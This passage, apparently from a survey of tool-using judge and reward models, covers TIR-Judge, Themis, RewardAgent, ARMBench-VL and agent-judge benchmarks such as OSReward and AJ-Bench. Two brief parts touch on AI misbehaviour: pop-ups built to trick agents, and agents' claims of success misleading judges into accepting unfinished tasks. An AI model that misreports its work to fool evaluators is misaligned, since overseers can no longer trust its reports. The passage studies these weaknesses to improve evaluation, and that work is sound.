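TIR-Judge provides better evidence that a judge can learn without a teacher. Xu and colleagues trained one version, TIR-Judge-Distill, on about 10,000 trajectories from Gemini-2.5-Flash before reinforcement learning. TIR-Judge-Zero started with reinforcement learning instead. The researchers then sampled four of its attempts at each prompt and kept a correct one that ran without errors, preferring short attempts or those with few tool calls. They fine-tuned the original model on these attempts, applied reinforcement learning again and repeated the process.

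On the response pairs from PPE Correctness, the 8-billion-parameter Zero version, trained without a teacher, averaged 75.7%, while Distill, the version with a teacher, averaged 73.0%. When the judges rated responses one at a time, Distill scored slightly higher, at 71.0% compared with 70.3% for Zero. A teacher therefore made little difference overall. But the starting model, Qwen3, could already write Python, and only about 5% of its code had syntax errors. Training without a teacher might work less well for tools that a model has never used, such as ARM-Thinker's page search.

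### Earlier designs

*Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2023) introduced Themis, an early reward model with a similar loop. Themis scores one answer at a time and can call seven tools, including a calculator, a translator, a weather service and Google search. Once it has the results, it generates a rationale, and a final layer converts all of this into a single score. Its training combines the pairwise loss used for scalar reward models with a loss for predicting the text of the tool calls, their results and the rationale. GPT-4 wrote the tool calls and rationales in the training examples.

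On a test set that the researchers built around those tools, Themis chose the better answer 93.3% of the time, compared with 75.6% for a reward model with the same base but no tools. With tools, accuracy rose from 33.7% to 90.9% on translation questions but fell from 72.4% to 64.9% on questions for Google search. Themis's near-chance scores on the three general benchmarks in the previous section suggest that its advantage did not carry over to ordinary response pairs.

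Themis and TIR-Judge treat tool results differently in training. Themis is trained to predict them, and its average accuracy fell from 93.3% to 90.9% when Li and colleagues removed this prediction term from the loss. Xu and colleagues exclude tool results from the loss so that TIR-Judge doesn't memorize particular outputs. Both models use the results as input when they reach a verdict.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, divide the work among several components. Their system, RewardAgent, is the one listed as Agentic Reward Model in the earlier score table. A router reads the instruction and decides which checks to run. The factuality check finds claims on which two responses differ, gathers evidence about them and scores each response. The instruction check extracts constraints such as a word limit, writes a Python test for each and runs it. If the code fails,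 the model sees the error and tries to fix it. RewardAgent then adds the results to the score from an ordinary reward model:

r(x, y) = λ · r_RM(x, y) + Σ wᵢ · aᵢ(x, y)

Here x is the instruction, y is the response, r_RM is the ordinary reward model's score and each aᵢ is the result of one check. The researchers set λ and every weight wᵢ to 1. Each check returns a value from 0 to 1, so a failed check lowers the total by at most one point. If the ordinary reward model prefers the faulty response by more than one point, the failed check won't change the verdict.

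Both checks help on the kinds of response pairs they target. Removing the factuality check lowered accuracy on RM-Bench's chat pairs from 73.1% to 54.0%. Removing the instruction check lowered accuracy on IFBench, a set of instruction-following pairs built by the same researchers, from 75.5% to 60.4%. But by default, the factuality check gets its evidence from the language model's own knowledge rather than a web search, so this part of the system is closer to a static judge. Adding Google search lowered the overall score from 72.5 to 70.3, and Peng and colleagues suggest that irrelevant search results may be the reason.

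The system that Findeis and colleagues built at Apple and Cambridge also selects its checks in advance. A language model answers questions about each response, such as whether running code might help, and the system selects checks based on the answers. If the checks seem useful for only one of the two responses, the system chooses at random between the tools and its fallback, an ordinary static judge.

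The fact check splits a response into individual claims and searches the web for each. The code check uses OpenAI's code interpreter, which can write and run several tests. The maths check needed its own instructions because the general code check worked poorly on maths in early trials.

This arrangement needs no training, and the static judge handles cases outside the tools' scope. But its steps are fixed once the checks begin, whereas ARM-Thinker can search again if it finds that it has looked at the wrong page. The model that makes the pipeline's final choice receives only the last conclusion from each code check. It can't inspect the tests behind that conclusion or request another check.

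## Building test items that call for image, document and text tools

Tools can improve a verdict only if the item leaves the judge something to find out. Ding and colleagues designed ARMBench-VL around such items. They adapted its 1,499 items from questions in four existing datasets, without collecting new images or documents. The original questions test whether a model can find an answer, while the adapted items test whether a judge can recognize a correct one.

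| Track | Source datasets | Items | What the judge compares or rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained perception | V\*Bench, VisualProbe | 550 | two responses (458 items) or four (92) |
| Long-document questions | MMLongBench-Doc | 460 | two responses (287) or one (173) |
| Instruction following | MM-IFEval | 489 | one response |

The 458 perception items with two responses include 295 that the paper labels only as pairwise. These may be the items with rewritten questions, which always have two responses.

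### Where the questions come from

V\*Bench is the small-object search test on which Hou and colleagues examined models' crops. UK Government BEIS's implementation, *V\*Bench*, has 191 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 115 ask about an attribute such as an object's color or material and offer four options. The other 76 ask how objects are placed relative to each other. The perception track has 550 items, so at least 359 must come from VisualProbe or reuse a V\*Bench question in another form.

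VisualProbe calls for the same kind of search. Its three official levels are easy, medium and hard, according to *LogT* (2026), a study of models that search images. It is much harder than V\*Bench, even for models with a zoom tool. In *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (2026), one such model, Mini-o3, answers 88.2% of V\*Bench correctly but only 67.0%, 50.4% and 48.0% of VisualProbe's three parts. How often a judge needs to zoom may therefore depend on how many items come from each dataset, and Ding and colleagues don't report those counts.

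The document questions come from MMLongBench-Doc. According to *Sculpting the Vector Space* (2026), a study of document retrieval, it has 1,082 expert-annotated questions about 135 PDF documents averaging 47.5 pages. The evidence can be in text, a table, a chart, an image or the page layout. Annotators reviewed their own work with feedback from a model and then checked each other's, so the source answers are fairly trustworthy. The questions are still difficult, and *SynthDocBench* (2026) notes that the best results on them remain far below what models achieve on single pages.

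About a third of the questions in MMLongBench-Doc need evidence from several pages, and about a fifth have no answer in the document. Ding and colleagues describe their track as asking about a specific page, but they don't say whether they removed the multi-page and unanswerable questions. This affects what the tools must do, because a judge can confirm a number by opening one page but might have to read the whole document to confirm that it contains no answer.

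MM-IFEval, the source of the third track, combines images with instructions that set conditions, such as a word limit. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), a later benchmark for the same skill in English and Chinese, credits the earlier text benchmark IFEval with introducing conditions that a program can check, covering length, keywords and format.

### From a question to competing responses

One source question asks which animals the four yellow patterns on a dark red box represent, and the answer is fish. A question and its answer are enough to test a model that answers questions, but testing a judge also requires finished responses for it to assess.

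Ding and colleagues first drop questions with very simple answers, such as yes or no. A wrong response to a yes/no question could only reverse the right one. The question about animals leaves room for a wrong response that names something specific and argues plausibly for it. This filter doesn't make guessing harder, since a judge choosing between fish and crabs still has only two options.

Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Thinking, a large open model that handles text and images, then writes the responses. Its prompt contains the image, the question and the correct answer. It must write one response that reaches the correct answer and either one or three others that take a similar approach but reach a wrong answer. Every response must sound confident, and none may hint at whether it is correct.

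A judge could use style to tell right from wrong in RewardBench's maths pairs, but that is harder here because one model writes all the responses. The right and wrong responses have the same tone and roughly the same length. The ones that answer "fish" and "crabs" even make the same kind of argument.

For some items, the model also rewrites the question as a request for a description. In the prompt's example, a question about the color of a hat worn by a man on a roof becomes a request to describe the man in detail. One description then gets the hat's color right and the other gets it wrong. The request no longer directs the judge to the hat, but if one description mentions a red hat and the other a blue hat, the judge can still work out what to check by comparing them.

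Rewriting also makes the labels less certain. The source dataset's label covers one fact, such as the color of the hat, but a detailed description contains many others. Qwen3-VL could get the hat right but the man's jacket wrong in the description labeled correct. The wrong description can also contain several errors, because the prompt specifies "some details that are slightly misleading or incorrect". A judge might reject it for a mistake that is easier to see than the intended one.

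Finally, Ding and colleagues remove items in which a wrong response accidentally includes the correct answer. Without this step, a response could discuss fish but conclude that the animals are crabs, leaving the judge unsure what it claims. The paper doesn't explain how they detect the correct answer, and a search for its exact words would miss a paraphrase. The paper also doesn't mention people checking the finished responses, although experts annotated the source questions for the document track.

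The question about the marketing chart on page 16 was made the same way, with paid search as the wrong answer. A wrong answer is harder to reject when the document seems to support it, as with the wrong zip code in the complaint-form example. The prompt requires only a plausible mistake, so not every wrong answer will have such support.

The paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose the response for each of the 173 single-response document items, or how many of these responses are correct. The supplement includes one prompt for judging a single response, but it tells the judge to check whether the response satisfies a constraint, which suits the instruction track better than a question about a chart.

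### Real mistakes in the instruction track

For the instruction track, Ding and colleagues selected outputs that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ARM-Thinker's base model, produced on MM-IFEval tasks, instead of using responses written to be wrong. The judge receives the instruction, one output and the constraint, and answers true or false. For the patio story, the constraint is a length of 120 to 150 words, and the correct answer is false.

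These mistakes are closer to the ones a reward model has to score in training, where the policy tries to follow the instruction and fails. They also narrow the task. The prompt gives the constraint in a separate field, so the judge doesn't have to work out which part of the request to check and can ignore the quality of the story.

When Qwen2.5-VL-7B serves as a judge, it assesses its own outputs. If it wrote 170 words because it cannot keep count, it may miss the error for the same reason when it judges the story. It scores 45.4% on this track, below the 50% expected from random guessing if the two labels were equally common. Other judges might catch the same mistakes without a tool, so this model's low score is weak evidence that the items require a tool.

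The paper doesn't say how the researchers decided which outputs satisfy their constraints. A program could have checked them, at least for length and keywords. If it was the same program that ARM-Thinker can call as a tool, a judge that gives it the right limits will reproduce the label, even when the program miscounts paragraphs. A judge that counts the paragraphs correctly could disagree with both the tool and the label. Labels from human readers would avoid this problem, though people also miscount.

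The image plays little part in these checks. The number of words in a story, for example, doesn't depend on how the patio looks. *Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs* (2026) criticizes MM-IFEval for this, giving an example in which a model fully satisfied the constraint without receiving the image. This limits what the track can show about vision, but a word counter is still just as useful for checking the responses.

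### Clues other than the evidence

A judge could choose correctly on the perception and document tracks without using the image or document if the responses contain clues to the right choice. Having a single author for the responses reduces this risk but does not remove it.

Ding and colleagues prompted Qwen3-VL to give a detailed analysis in every response, but they also told it to explain the correct response concisely and avoid "excessive analysis or length". They set no such limit for the wrong responses. This may have made the correct responses slightly shorter or more direct. Ding and colleagues say that the responses have similar style and length, but they don't report average lengths or test whether a judge can tell correct responses from wrong ones by style.

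Qwen3-VL also explains an answer known to be correct in one response and invents support for a mistake in the others. Its invented explanations might be vaguer, or rely more often on general claims about what is typical. ARM-Thinker could have learned to detect such differences, because its training data also included deliberately flawed responses. But GPT-4o-mini wrote those, so what ARM-Thinker learned from them may not apply to Qwen3-VL's.

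A judge that has never seen the red box might also use general knowledge and guess fish, because fish are more common than crabs on food packaging. But a model told to invent a plausible wrong answer may choose the most typical one, and a judge that prefers typical answers would then do worse than chance, as static judges did on Findeis and colleagues' hard code pairs.

Some ARMBench-VL scores are consistent with misleading clues. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores only 41.1% on the document track, although guessing between two options would give about 50%. The model may prefer some feature of the wrong responses, or it may have given some verdicts in a format that the scoring program couldn't read. The published scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

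ARM-Thinker may have a further advantage from the similarity between its training data and the test:

| Skill | Source of ARM-Thinker's training examples | Source of test items |
|---|---|---|
| zooming into images | DeepEyes training data | V\*Bench, VisualProbe |
| searching documents | MP-DocVQA | MMLongBench-Doc |
| checking instructions | MM-IFEngine | MM-IFEval |

None of the names match, and nothing in the paper suggests that test items leaked into training. The instruction datasets are the most closely related. MM-IFEngine generates instruction-following data, and many of the same researchers published it together with MM-IFEval. ARM-Thinker's text validators also follow MM-IFEngine's format. The training examples, tools and test therefore probably share many types of constraint. GPT-4o did not have that preparation, so ARM-Thinker's four-point lead on this track may partly reflect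 familiarity with those types of constraint.

Overlap between the document sources is harder to assess. MMLongBench-Doc takes some documents from older datasets, so it could share documents with another collection. The paper's account of building the benchmark doesn't mention a search for shared documents or images.

The problem could grow as others train new judges. *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* trains its models on a filtered version of VisualProbe, so a judge built from one of them would have been trained on one of ARMBench-VL's sources. Even if the training and test questions differed, part of the judge's score could come from familiarity with the kinds of questions in VisualProbe.

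### Did GPT-4o have tools?

Ding and colleagues call ARMBench-VL "the first multimodal reward benchmark that requires tool use". Taken literally, a judge without tools could only guess. GPT-4o averages 63.3% across the tracks, 1.3 points behind ARM-Thinker, so the claim depends heavily on whether GPT-4o had tools.

| Judge | Perception | Instructions | Documents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARM-Thinker, with tools | 67.6 | 73.8 | 52.4 | 64.6 |
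| GPT-4o | 61.8 | 69.5 | 58.7 | 63.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 56.7 | 57.7 | 52.0 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.6 | 56.6 | 47.6 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no tools | 51.8 | 45.4 | 41.1 | 46.1 |

GPT-4o probably had no tools in the main comparison, although neither the paper nor its supplement says whether it did. The supplement lists GPT-4o among general-purpose models, separately from models trained to use visual tools, and says that the prompt explaining tool calls is for agent-style models such as ARM-Thinker. The scores of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, another general-purpose model, also suggest that GPT-4o had no tools. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 46.1 in the main comparison, the same as in a separate test with tools switched off. ARM-Thinker's 64.6 is its score with tools on, so the main comparison mixes judges with and without tools.

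Some doubt remains, because the paper also says that ARMBench-VL provides a toolkit from which models can choose freely. Ding and colleagues have announced an extension to an evaluation toolkit that lets other models work in ARM-Thinker's loop, with full access to its tools. They could have tested GPT-4o that way, but their announcement doesn't link the extension to any published score.

A new run might not settle the question either. The documentation for OpenCompass' *VLMEvalKit*, the toolkit in question, warns that it is not designed to reproduce the exact accuracy reported in every benchmark's original paper. One reason is that the toolkit gives all models the same prompt template by default, and some models work better with their own. If GPT-4o scored 61 or 66 in a new run without tools, the difference from 63.3 could come from the prompt.

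The original paper could have described the models' access to tools in a few sentences. *LogT* lists the models that use a zoom tool in a separate group, gives the instruction it added for open models without tools, and states that OpenAI's o3 had a code interpreter when it answered the VisualProbe questions.

It is also unclear what judges without tools saw on the document track. The prompt for agents, which Ding and colleagues reprint in the supplement to the conference version, describes a combined image with page 1 in the top left corner and the other pages following in rows, but it does not give the image's size. A document of average length would fill a grid of about seven by seven pages, so each page would get about a seventh of the width. At that scale, the chart on page 16 could be readable only if the image is very large.

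GPT-4o may have received each page separately at a readable size, in which case it could have read the answer directly and a search tool would mainly have reduced how much it had to read. If it received the same small combined image instead, it would have had to rely on whatever it could make out and any clues in the responses.

GPT-4o does best relative to ARM-Thinker on this track, where it leads by 6.3 points. InternVL3.5-8B, a much smaller open model, almost equals ARM-Thinker there. Page search should be most useful on long documents, so these results cast some doubt on the claim that the track requires it. But they could also mean that ARM-Thinker's search often returns the wrong pages, or that the model reads dense pages badly. If so, better tools could solve items that ARM-Thinker gets wrong.

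GPT-4o's score is also compatible with most of the items requiring tools. A judge that could settle 17% of the document items without tools and guessed on the rest would score about 58.7%, the same as GPT-4o. The claim that every item requires tools would then be wrong, but most of them still could.

Results on the source questions suggest that some judges fail for reasons unrelated to zooming. Without tools, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers 75.4% of V\*Bench correctly and Qwen3-VL-8B answers 82.2%. As judges on the perception track, they score 51.8% and 47.6%. The comparison is rough, since the track also includes harder questions from VisualProbe and items with four responses. Still, both models can evidently identify many of these details when they answer a question directly, but may miss them when two confident responses support different answers. Better training as a judge could fix that without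 any tool.

Ding and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version in the proceedings of CVPR, a computer vision conference, in June 2026. It reports the same headline gains as the December 2025 preprint. The supplement has the same item counts and prompts, and still doesn't say whether GPT-4o had tools or how it received the documents. The supplement omits the preprint's discussion of broader impact and future directions.

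### Checking whether an item needs a tool

An item is tool-dependent for a particular judge if the judge gets it right more often with tools than without. Testing this takes at least two runs with the same judge. Two more runs would help explain the result. In one, researchers hide the image or document and leave the rest of the item unchanged. In the other, they give the judge the right evidence directly, so it doesn't have to find it.

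| Run | Red box | Marketing channels | Patio story |
|---|---|---|---|
| evidence hidden | no photograph | no document | no photograph |
| ordinary run without tools | whole photograph | all pages, as the benchmark presents them | photograph and story |
| evidence supplied | enlarged crop of the box | page 16 at full size | the story's word count |
| tools available | judge can crop | judge can search for pages | judge can run the word-count check |

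Suppose a judge picks fish about half the time without the photograph, no more often with the whole photograph, and almost every time with an enlarged crop of the box. The photograph then contains the deciding detail, but this judge needs a closer view to use it. If it also picks fish much more often when it can make its own crops, the item is tool-dependent for that judge.

A judge that reliably picks fish when the photograph is hidden must be relying on the wording or on general knowledge. The same is true of a judge that reliably picks crabs, even though its accuracy is zero. From the accuracy score alone, a reader might conclude that the second judge needs to look more closely at the box, when it may just prefer the more typical answer.

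If even the enlarged crop doesn't help, the label may be wrong, the photograph may be too blurred, or the judge may be unable to recognize the animals. If the crop helps but giving the judge tools doesn't, the judge is probably using the tool badly, for instance by cropping the shelf next to the box. Such an item still requires zooming in, so it would be a mistake to discard it because one judge failed to do that.

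Each run must be repeated several times, with the responses in different orders, because a single correct verdict may be luck. The result applies only to the judge that was tested.

In the instruction track, hiding the photograph of the patio should not affect the verdict, because the word limit applies only to the story. That would show that the item doesn't test vision, but the judge might still need a tool to count. Supplying the word count is more useful, because if the judge still gives the wrong verdict when told that the story has 170 words, miscounting doesn't explain the error.

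Ding and colleagues report ARMBench-VL results with and without tools for two judges, ARM-Thinker and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. ARM-Thinker improves with tools, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B gets slightly worse. The paper gives only averages over the whole benchmark, so the results don't show which items, or even which tracks, tools helped on.

They don't report a run with the evidence hidden or one with it supplied. Both would be easy to add for the document track. The example about marketing channels already records page 16 as the source of the evidence, so if the other items have the same annotation, a program could give the judge the right page or leave out the document.

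## Judging agents' work from recordings and in restored environments

An agent's trajectory may not record everything the agent changed in its files or databases. Some researchers still test judges on the trajectory alone. Others rebuild the environment as the agent left it and let the judge inspect it.

### Four benchmarks of recordings

In four benchmarks, the judge can only read the material it is given. *Agent-RewardBench* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tests judges on single steps of an agent's task. *CUARewardBench* (Youtu-Agent Team at Tencent, 2025) tests them on whole attempts at desktop tasks, and *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds websites and phones. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) has judges assess planned tool calls without seeing their results.

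| Benchmark | What the judge sees | Size | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-RewardBench | one step of a task and two proposed answers | 1,136 pairs | correct or safe answers, checked by three graduate students |
| CUARewardBench | screenshots of the whole attempt | 272 trajectories, 346 single steps | human annotators |
| OSReward | the last five screens, plus the agent's thoughts and actions at every step | 1,019 trajectories | three annotators each, with two senior reviewers for disagreements |
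| AgentJudgeBench | a request, the available tools and the planned calls | 3,808 synthetic records | a program that compares the calls with a reference sequence |

The steps in Agent-RewardBench come from seven settings, including websites, phone apps, driving and Minecraft. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest average score, 61.6%. On safety items, such as those with a pop-up designed to trick the agent, GPT-4o averaged 39.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 22.4%, both well below the 50% expected from guessing. The benchmark is hard partly by design, because Men and colleagues ran three small models on ten candidate pairs per question and kept pairs that were moderately or very difficult for those models. The same three models scored below 50% on the finished benchmark, which the selection alone could explain. All twelve judges date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

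CUARewardBench uses trajectories from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer. Seven agents produced the trajectories, of which 139 succeeded and 133 failed. The best single judge was GLM-4.5V, an open model, which matched 82.0% of the labels with the better of two prompts. The Youtu-Agent Team then combined three judge runs and accepted a verdict only when all three agreed. With this method, 89.8% of success verdicts and 93.3% of failure verdicts were right. The published rates imply that it gave no verdict on about a third of the trajectories.

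Sun and colleagues tested 27 judges, and the best, Claude Opus 4.8, matched 89.7% of the labels. Two-thirds of errors were false positives, in which a judge accepted an unfinished task. The researchers also built a harder subset of 284 trajectories, mostly ones on which their annotators had initially disagreed. The best judge scored 69.7% on this subset, no better than a judge that calls every attempt a failure.

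They trace the false positives to the agent's account of its work. Removing the text of the agent's thoughts and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of verdicts. Showing three final screens instead of five changed accuracy by less than half a point. Judges therefore rely heavily on the text, and an agent that ends by announcing success can mislead them. The screenshot tests always left at least one screen in place, so they show that extra screens add little but not that judges ignore the screen.

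AgentJudgeBench isolates an earlier stage of an agent's work. Five models write sequences of tool calls for business requests, and a judge scores each sequence on its choice of tools, its arguments, its order and its coverage of the request. The judge can give 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. Agreement on one score is

1 − |p − ℓ|

where p is the program's score and ℓ is the judge's. A judge that gives 1 where the program gives 0.75 therefore gets 75% credit.

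Verma and colleagues report that on the hardest requests, without the reference sequence, all six main judges have agreement rates of 77% to 82%. Rates in their full results range from 69.0% to 84.6%, mostly depending on which model wrote the calls. For calls by any one model, the best and worst judges differ by at most 4.3 points, although the judges range from an open model with 20 billion parameters to GPT-5.4.

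Some of this similarity comes from the test itself. The standard prompt has judges give full marks by default, and changing the default to half marks raised agreement by 4.1 to 5.6 points for calls from the two weakest models. The hard requests are also vaguer rewrites of easier ones but keep the same reference sequence, so a reasonable alternative plan can lose marks. A human annotator agreed with 92.7% of the program's scores on 120 hard records, so some reference scores may be wrong, but too few to explain the whole shortfall.

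### What a recording can hide

In one CUARewardBench task, an agent has to use GIMP, an image editor, to compress an image to under 600KB. The agent succeeds, but no screenshot shows the size of the saved file. A judge could quickly check the size in the file's properties, but the recording doesn't include them.

Other evidence can go missing in the same way:

| Question | What the recording may show | What would settle it |
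|---|---|---|
| Is the image under 600KB? | the export window | the saved file |
| Does the flight reservation exist? | a message that says so | the row in the database |
| Does the strike-through cover the whole line? | a small picture of the page | the document's formatting |
| Did the film open on the same day in two countries? | a report with links | the pages behind the links |

The strike-through question comes from another CUARewardBench example, in which the agent missed the last few characters of the line. Unlike the file size, this mistake was visible in the screenshots, but the judge overlooked it and accepted the work.

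Oversights of this kind seem far more common than missing evidence, at least on this benchmark. The Youtu-Agent Team examined 53 of GLM-4.5V's wrong verdicts and blamed faulty reasoning for 19, misread screens for 16, misread actions for 9 and lack of knowledge for 8. Only the GIMP case involved a fact that the screenshots could not show. However, the count covers only wrong verdicts, so it omits cases where the judge accepted a success it could not verify and happened to be right.

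The labels can also depend on the recording. OSReward's annotators read every screenshot, thought and action, whereas the judges get only the last five screens. But if a saved file contains a fault that no screen displayed, the annotators could miss it too and label the attempt a success. A judge that opened the file and found the fault would then be marked wrong. A benchmark with such labels can measure how well a judge reads a recording, but it can't fairly measure how much the judge would gain by checking beyond it.

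### What happens when the record gets shorter

Judges in practice often get less than a full recording. A long task may exceed what the model can read at once, or one agent may hand part of the work to another and receive only the result. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, measure the damage. They take stored trajectories, hide part of each one and leave the task, the label and the judge unchanged. They hide evidence in three ways:

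- **Grouping:** one high-level action replaces several small operations and their results.
- **Delegation:** the judge sees that another agent did part of the work and what it returned, but not how it did it.
- **Compaction:** a marker replaces the earlier history, while recent steps remain, including the last tool call and its result.

The failure rate is the share of cases judged correctly with the original record in which the shorter record leads the same judge to a wrong verdict or to no usable verdict. Across four benchmarks, seven judge models and four ways of judging, the rate was 31.0% for grouping, 30.9% for delegation and 20.3% for compaction.

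These rates combine two very different outcomes. The researchers break down the failures under grouping as follows:

| Way of judging | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|
| judge answers directly | 15.8% | 0.7% |
| judge first states whether the evidence is sufficient | 10.6% | 24.0% |
| judge then audits its own verdict in a second pass | 9.4% | 39.9% |

The direct judge has the lowest total and the most wrong verdicts. Withholding a verdict because key steps are missing may be sensible, especially if a person can step in. If verdicts are used directly in training, a missing verdict means losing a sample, while a wrong one rewards the wrong behavior.

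In the remaining arrangement, the judge could ask for more of the original trajectory. Its failure rate under grouping was 25.0%, compared with 16.4% for the direct judge, so being able to ask for more did not make verdicts more stable by this measure. The comparison is rough because each way of judging starts from a different set of initially correct verdicts.

When the researchers restored the hidden steps, 85.5% of the failures became correct again, though some of those verdicts would have changed without the added evidence. In a smaller experiment with two judge models and two benchmarks, Sheshanarayana and Goli asked the judges again with the same shortened record, and between 22.5% and 33.1% of the failures recovered. Restoring only the names and order of the tools brought recovery to between 34.0% and 53.9%. Restoring the exact steps brought it to between 73.6% and 82.5%, so the details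 of the steps clearly matter.

All of this evidence was in the original recording. No amount of restored history would reveal the size of the GIMP file.

### How AJ-Bench chooses tasks

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives judges access to the environment that contains the evidence. Shi and colleagues list one earlier benchmark that did so, DevAI, but it covers only code. AJ-Bench first appeared in April 2026, then in July in the Findings of ACL, a computational linguistics conference. It has 155 tasks, 516 trajectories and 60 tools in three areas: web search, files and databases, and office software.

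| Part | Source of tasks | Tasks | Trajectories | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad web search | WideSearch | 9 | 27 | 22, shared by both search parts |
| Deep web search | Mind2Web 2 | 52 | 156 | 22, shared by both search parts |
| Files | MCPMark | 24 | 129 | 14 |
| Databases | MCPMark | 18 | 100 | 9 |
| Presentations | OSWorld | 21 | 42 | 15, shared by all office parts |
| Text documents | OSWorld | 12 | 24 | 15, shared by all office parts |
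| Spreadsheets | OSWorld | 19 | 38 | 15, shared by all office parts |

The tasks come from existing agent benchmarks. Mind2Web 2 tasks require research that links several facts, and WideSearch tasks require broad collections of information, often in a table. MCPMark tests agents that use tools. Shi and colleagues selected tasks that a judge can check, but not at a glance.

For web search, they removed tasks with short answers that are easy to verify, and removed or rewrote tasks about things that change quickly, such as prices, ratings and travel. They then rewrote many of the remaining Mind2Web 2 tasks that had a single fixed answer so that several answers would be valid. One asks for any three films from 2024 that opened in cinemas on the same date in mainland China and the United States. No answer key could list every acceptable response, so the judge has to check whichever films the agent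 named.

Removing changeable facts makes results easier to repeat, but it also removes the cases where a static judge's knowledge is most likely to be outdated, so AJ-Bench may understate how much web access helps a judge with current information.

For files and databases, the researchers left out tasks with ambiguous descriptions and tasks so difficult that few agents succeed, since they needed both successes and failures. For office software, they ran tasks repeatedly and kept those that ended in the same state each time. They dropped tasks with unpredictable pop-up windows or instructions that depend on taste. The remaining tasks are easier to restore and label than everyday office work, where requests like making a slide look better are normal.

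### Choosing the trajectories

If successful and failed attempts looked different, a judge could tell them apart without checking the work. In OSReward, failed attempts are markedly longer than successful ones, so a judge could score somewhat better by counting steps. For the office tasks, Shi and colleagues deliberately picked some long successes and some short failures. They also used attempts by several agents, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, so that a judge couldn't succeed by recognizing one agent's habits.

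The file and database trajectories also come from different models, and the researchers rewrote them all in one format. They kept up to three successes and three failures per task. These choices make the benchmark better at testing whether a judge can check work, but less representative of what agents normally do. A developer whose agent fails nine times in ten can't assume that a judge will have the same error rate on that agent's work as on the benchmark.

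Unlike the others, the search trajectories are finished reports from the research tools of Google, xAI and Perplexity, three per task, with no record of the searches behind them. The researchers discarded poor reports. For the Mind2Web 2 tasks, they had GPT-5 extract the parts relevant to the question and then fixed the formatting by hand, so the judge checks an edited report and its links. These reports make up about 35% of AJ-Bench's trajectories, and they can't be used to test whether a judge notices a bad step on the way to an answer.

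### Where the labels come from

Every label is either success or failure. A file task gets one label for the whole trajectory, while a search report gets one for each item in it, so a report on the three films could have two items labeled success and one labeled failure.

For the Mind2Web 2 tasks, human annotators wrote a list of criteria for each report and marked every criterion. GPT-4.1 then used the criteria to split the report into items. For WideSearch, the labels come from a majority vote among six models. The vote can tie, and if most of the models make the same mistake, the label is wrong.

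AJ-Bench also tests versions of two of the voters, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as judges, so they may get credit for agreeing with themselves. The WideSearch part contains only 27 trajectories but makes up one-seventh of the overall score, so this weakness affects that score more than the number of trajectories suggests.

For the other labels, scripts checked the agents' work first and people then reviewed the results. MCPMark supplies a script for each task that checks the final files or database, and OSWorld's scripts compare an agent's document with a correct one. For the office tasks, people inspected every trajectory, because a script may not anticipate every correct solution or every way to go wrong. Sun and colleagues' results also support reviewing the scripts' verdicts. Even their best judges disagreed with existing benchmarks' own checks on roughly a quarter of desktop verdicts. Some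 of those disagreements are surely the judges' mistakes, but the checks are imperfect too.

Manual review can't remove all ambiguity. In one file task, the agent is told to move files with duplicate content into a folder. The script requires it to move every copy, though the instruction could reasonably be read as allowing one copy to stay in place.

### Restoring what the agent left behind

AJ-Bench stores the agent's actions and a description of how to set up the task, rather than a finished copy of each environment. Software repeats the actions in their original order, and the judge can start using its tools once the replay reaches the final recorded state. File and database tasks run on a local machine, and each office trajectory gets its own rented virtual computer.

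The separate computers let many judgments run at once. A judge with live access can also change the evidence, and the separate computers confine any damage to that judge's copy. In one office example, the judge clicks on a picture to select it. If it accidentally dragged the picture across the slide, the other copies would stay intact.

The task in that example is to move an image to the right side of slide 2. The judge reads the accessibility tree, a text description of the on-screen elements and their positions. The image's left edge has moved from 364 to 930, past the middle of the slide at about 834, so the judge accepts the move. The tree stored with the last recorded step already listed the image at 930, so in this case the live desktop only confirmed what a full recording contained. It also couldn't show whether "right side" meant against the slide's right edge, and the image ends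 210 units short of that edge.

Replay works best when the same command always has the same effect, such as writing a given text to a given file. A program that records the current time would produce a different value on the second run. Mouse actions are more fragile because they depend on screen positions. In the slide example, if a window opened late or in another place, the agent's drag would put the picture somewhere else.

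Shi and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping only office tasks with repeatable results. Any remaining mismatch would be hard to detect from a score, because the label describes the original attempt while the judge inspects the replay. If the drag fails in the replay, a judge that correctly reports an image on the left will be marked wrong.

*WeaveBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, gives its judge saved files from the attempt. The judge, an agent running on GPT-5.5, can open the files the tested agent produced, view images one at a time and go back through the trajectory. Saved files can't differ from the original attempt as a replay can, but they include only what the researchers thought to save. WeaveBench also uses its judge's verdicts to score agents and doesn't score the judge itself, although a co-author spot-checked the verdicts against the trajectories.

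### Checking a timeline file

A file task from AJ-Bench shows what a judge does with a restored environment. The agent has to read all the files in a folder, find every date in 2024 and list them in a new file called timeline.txt. Each line must give a file's path and a date, in chronological order. The task also sets rules for incomplete and repeated dates:

- If a file gives only a month, the agent uses the first day of that month.
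- If it gives only a year, the agent skips it.
- A period counts from its first day.
- Several tasks on the same date in one file count once.

In its short trajectory, the agent lists the folders it may use, displays their structure, reads a batch of files, writes timeline.txt and announces that it has finished. The trajectory printed in the paper includes the calls but not their results. A static judge with that record could see what the agent wrote, but it couldn't check the dates against the original files.

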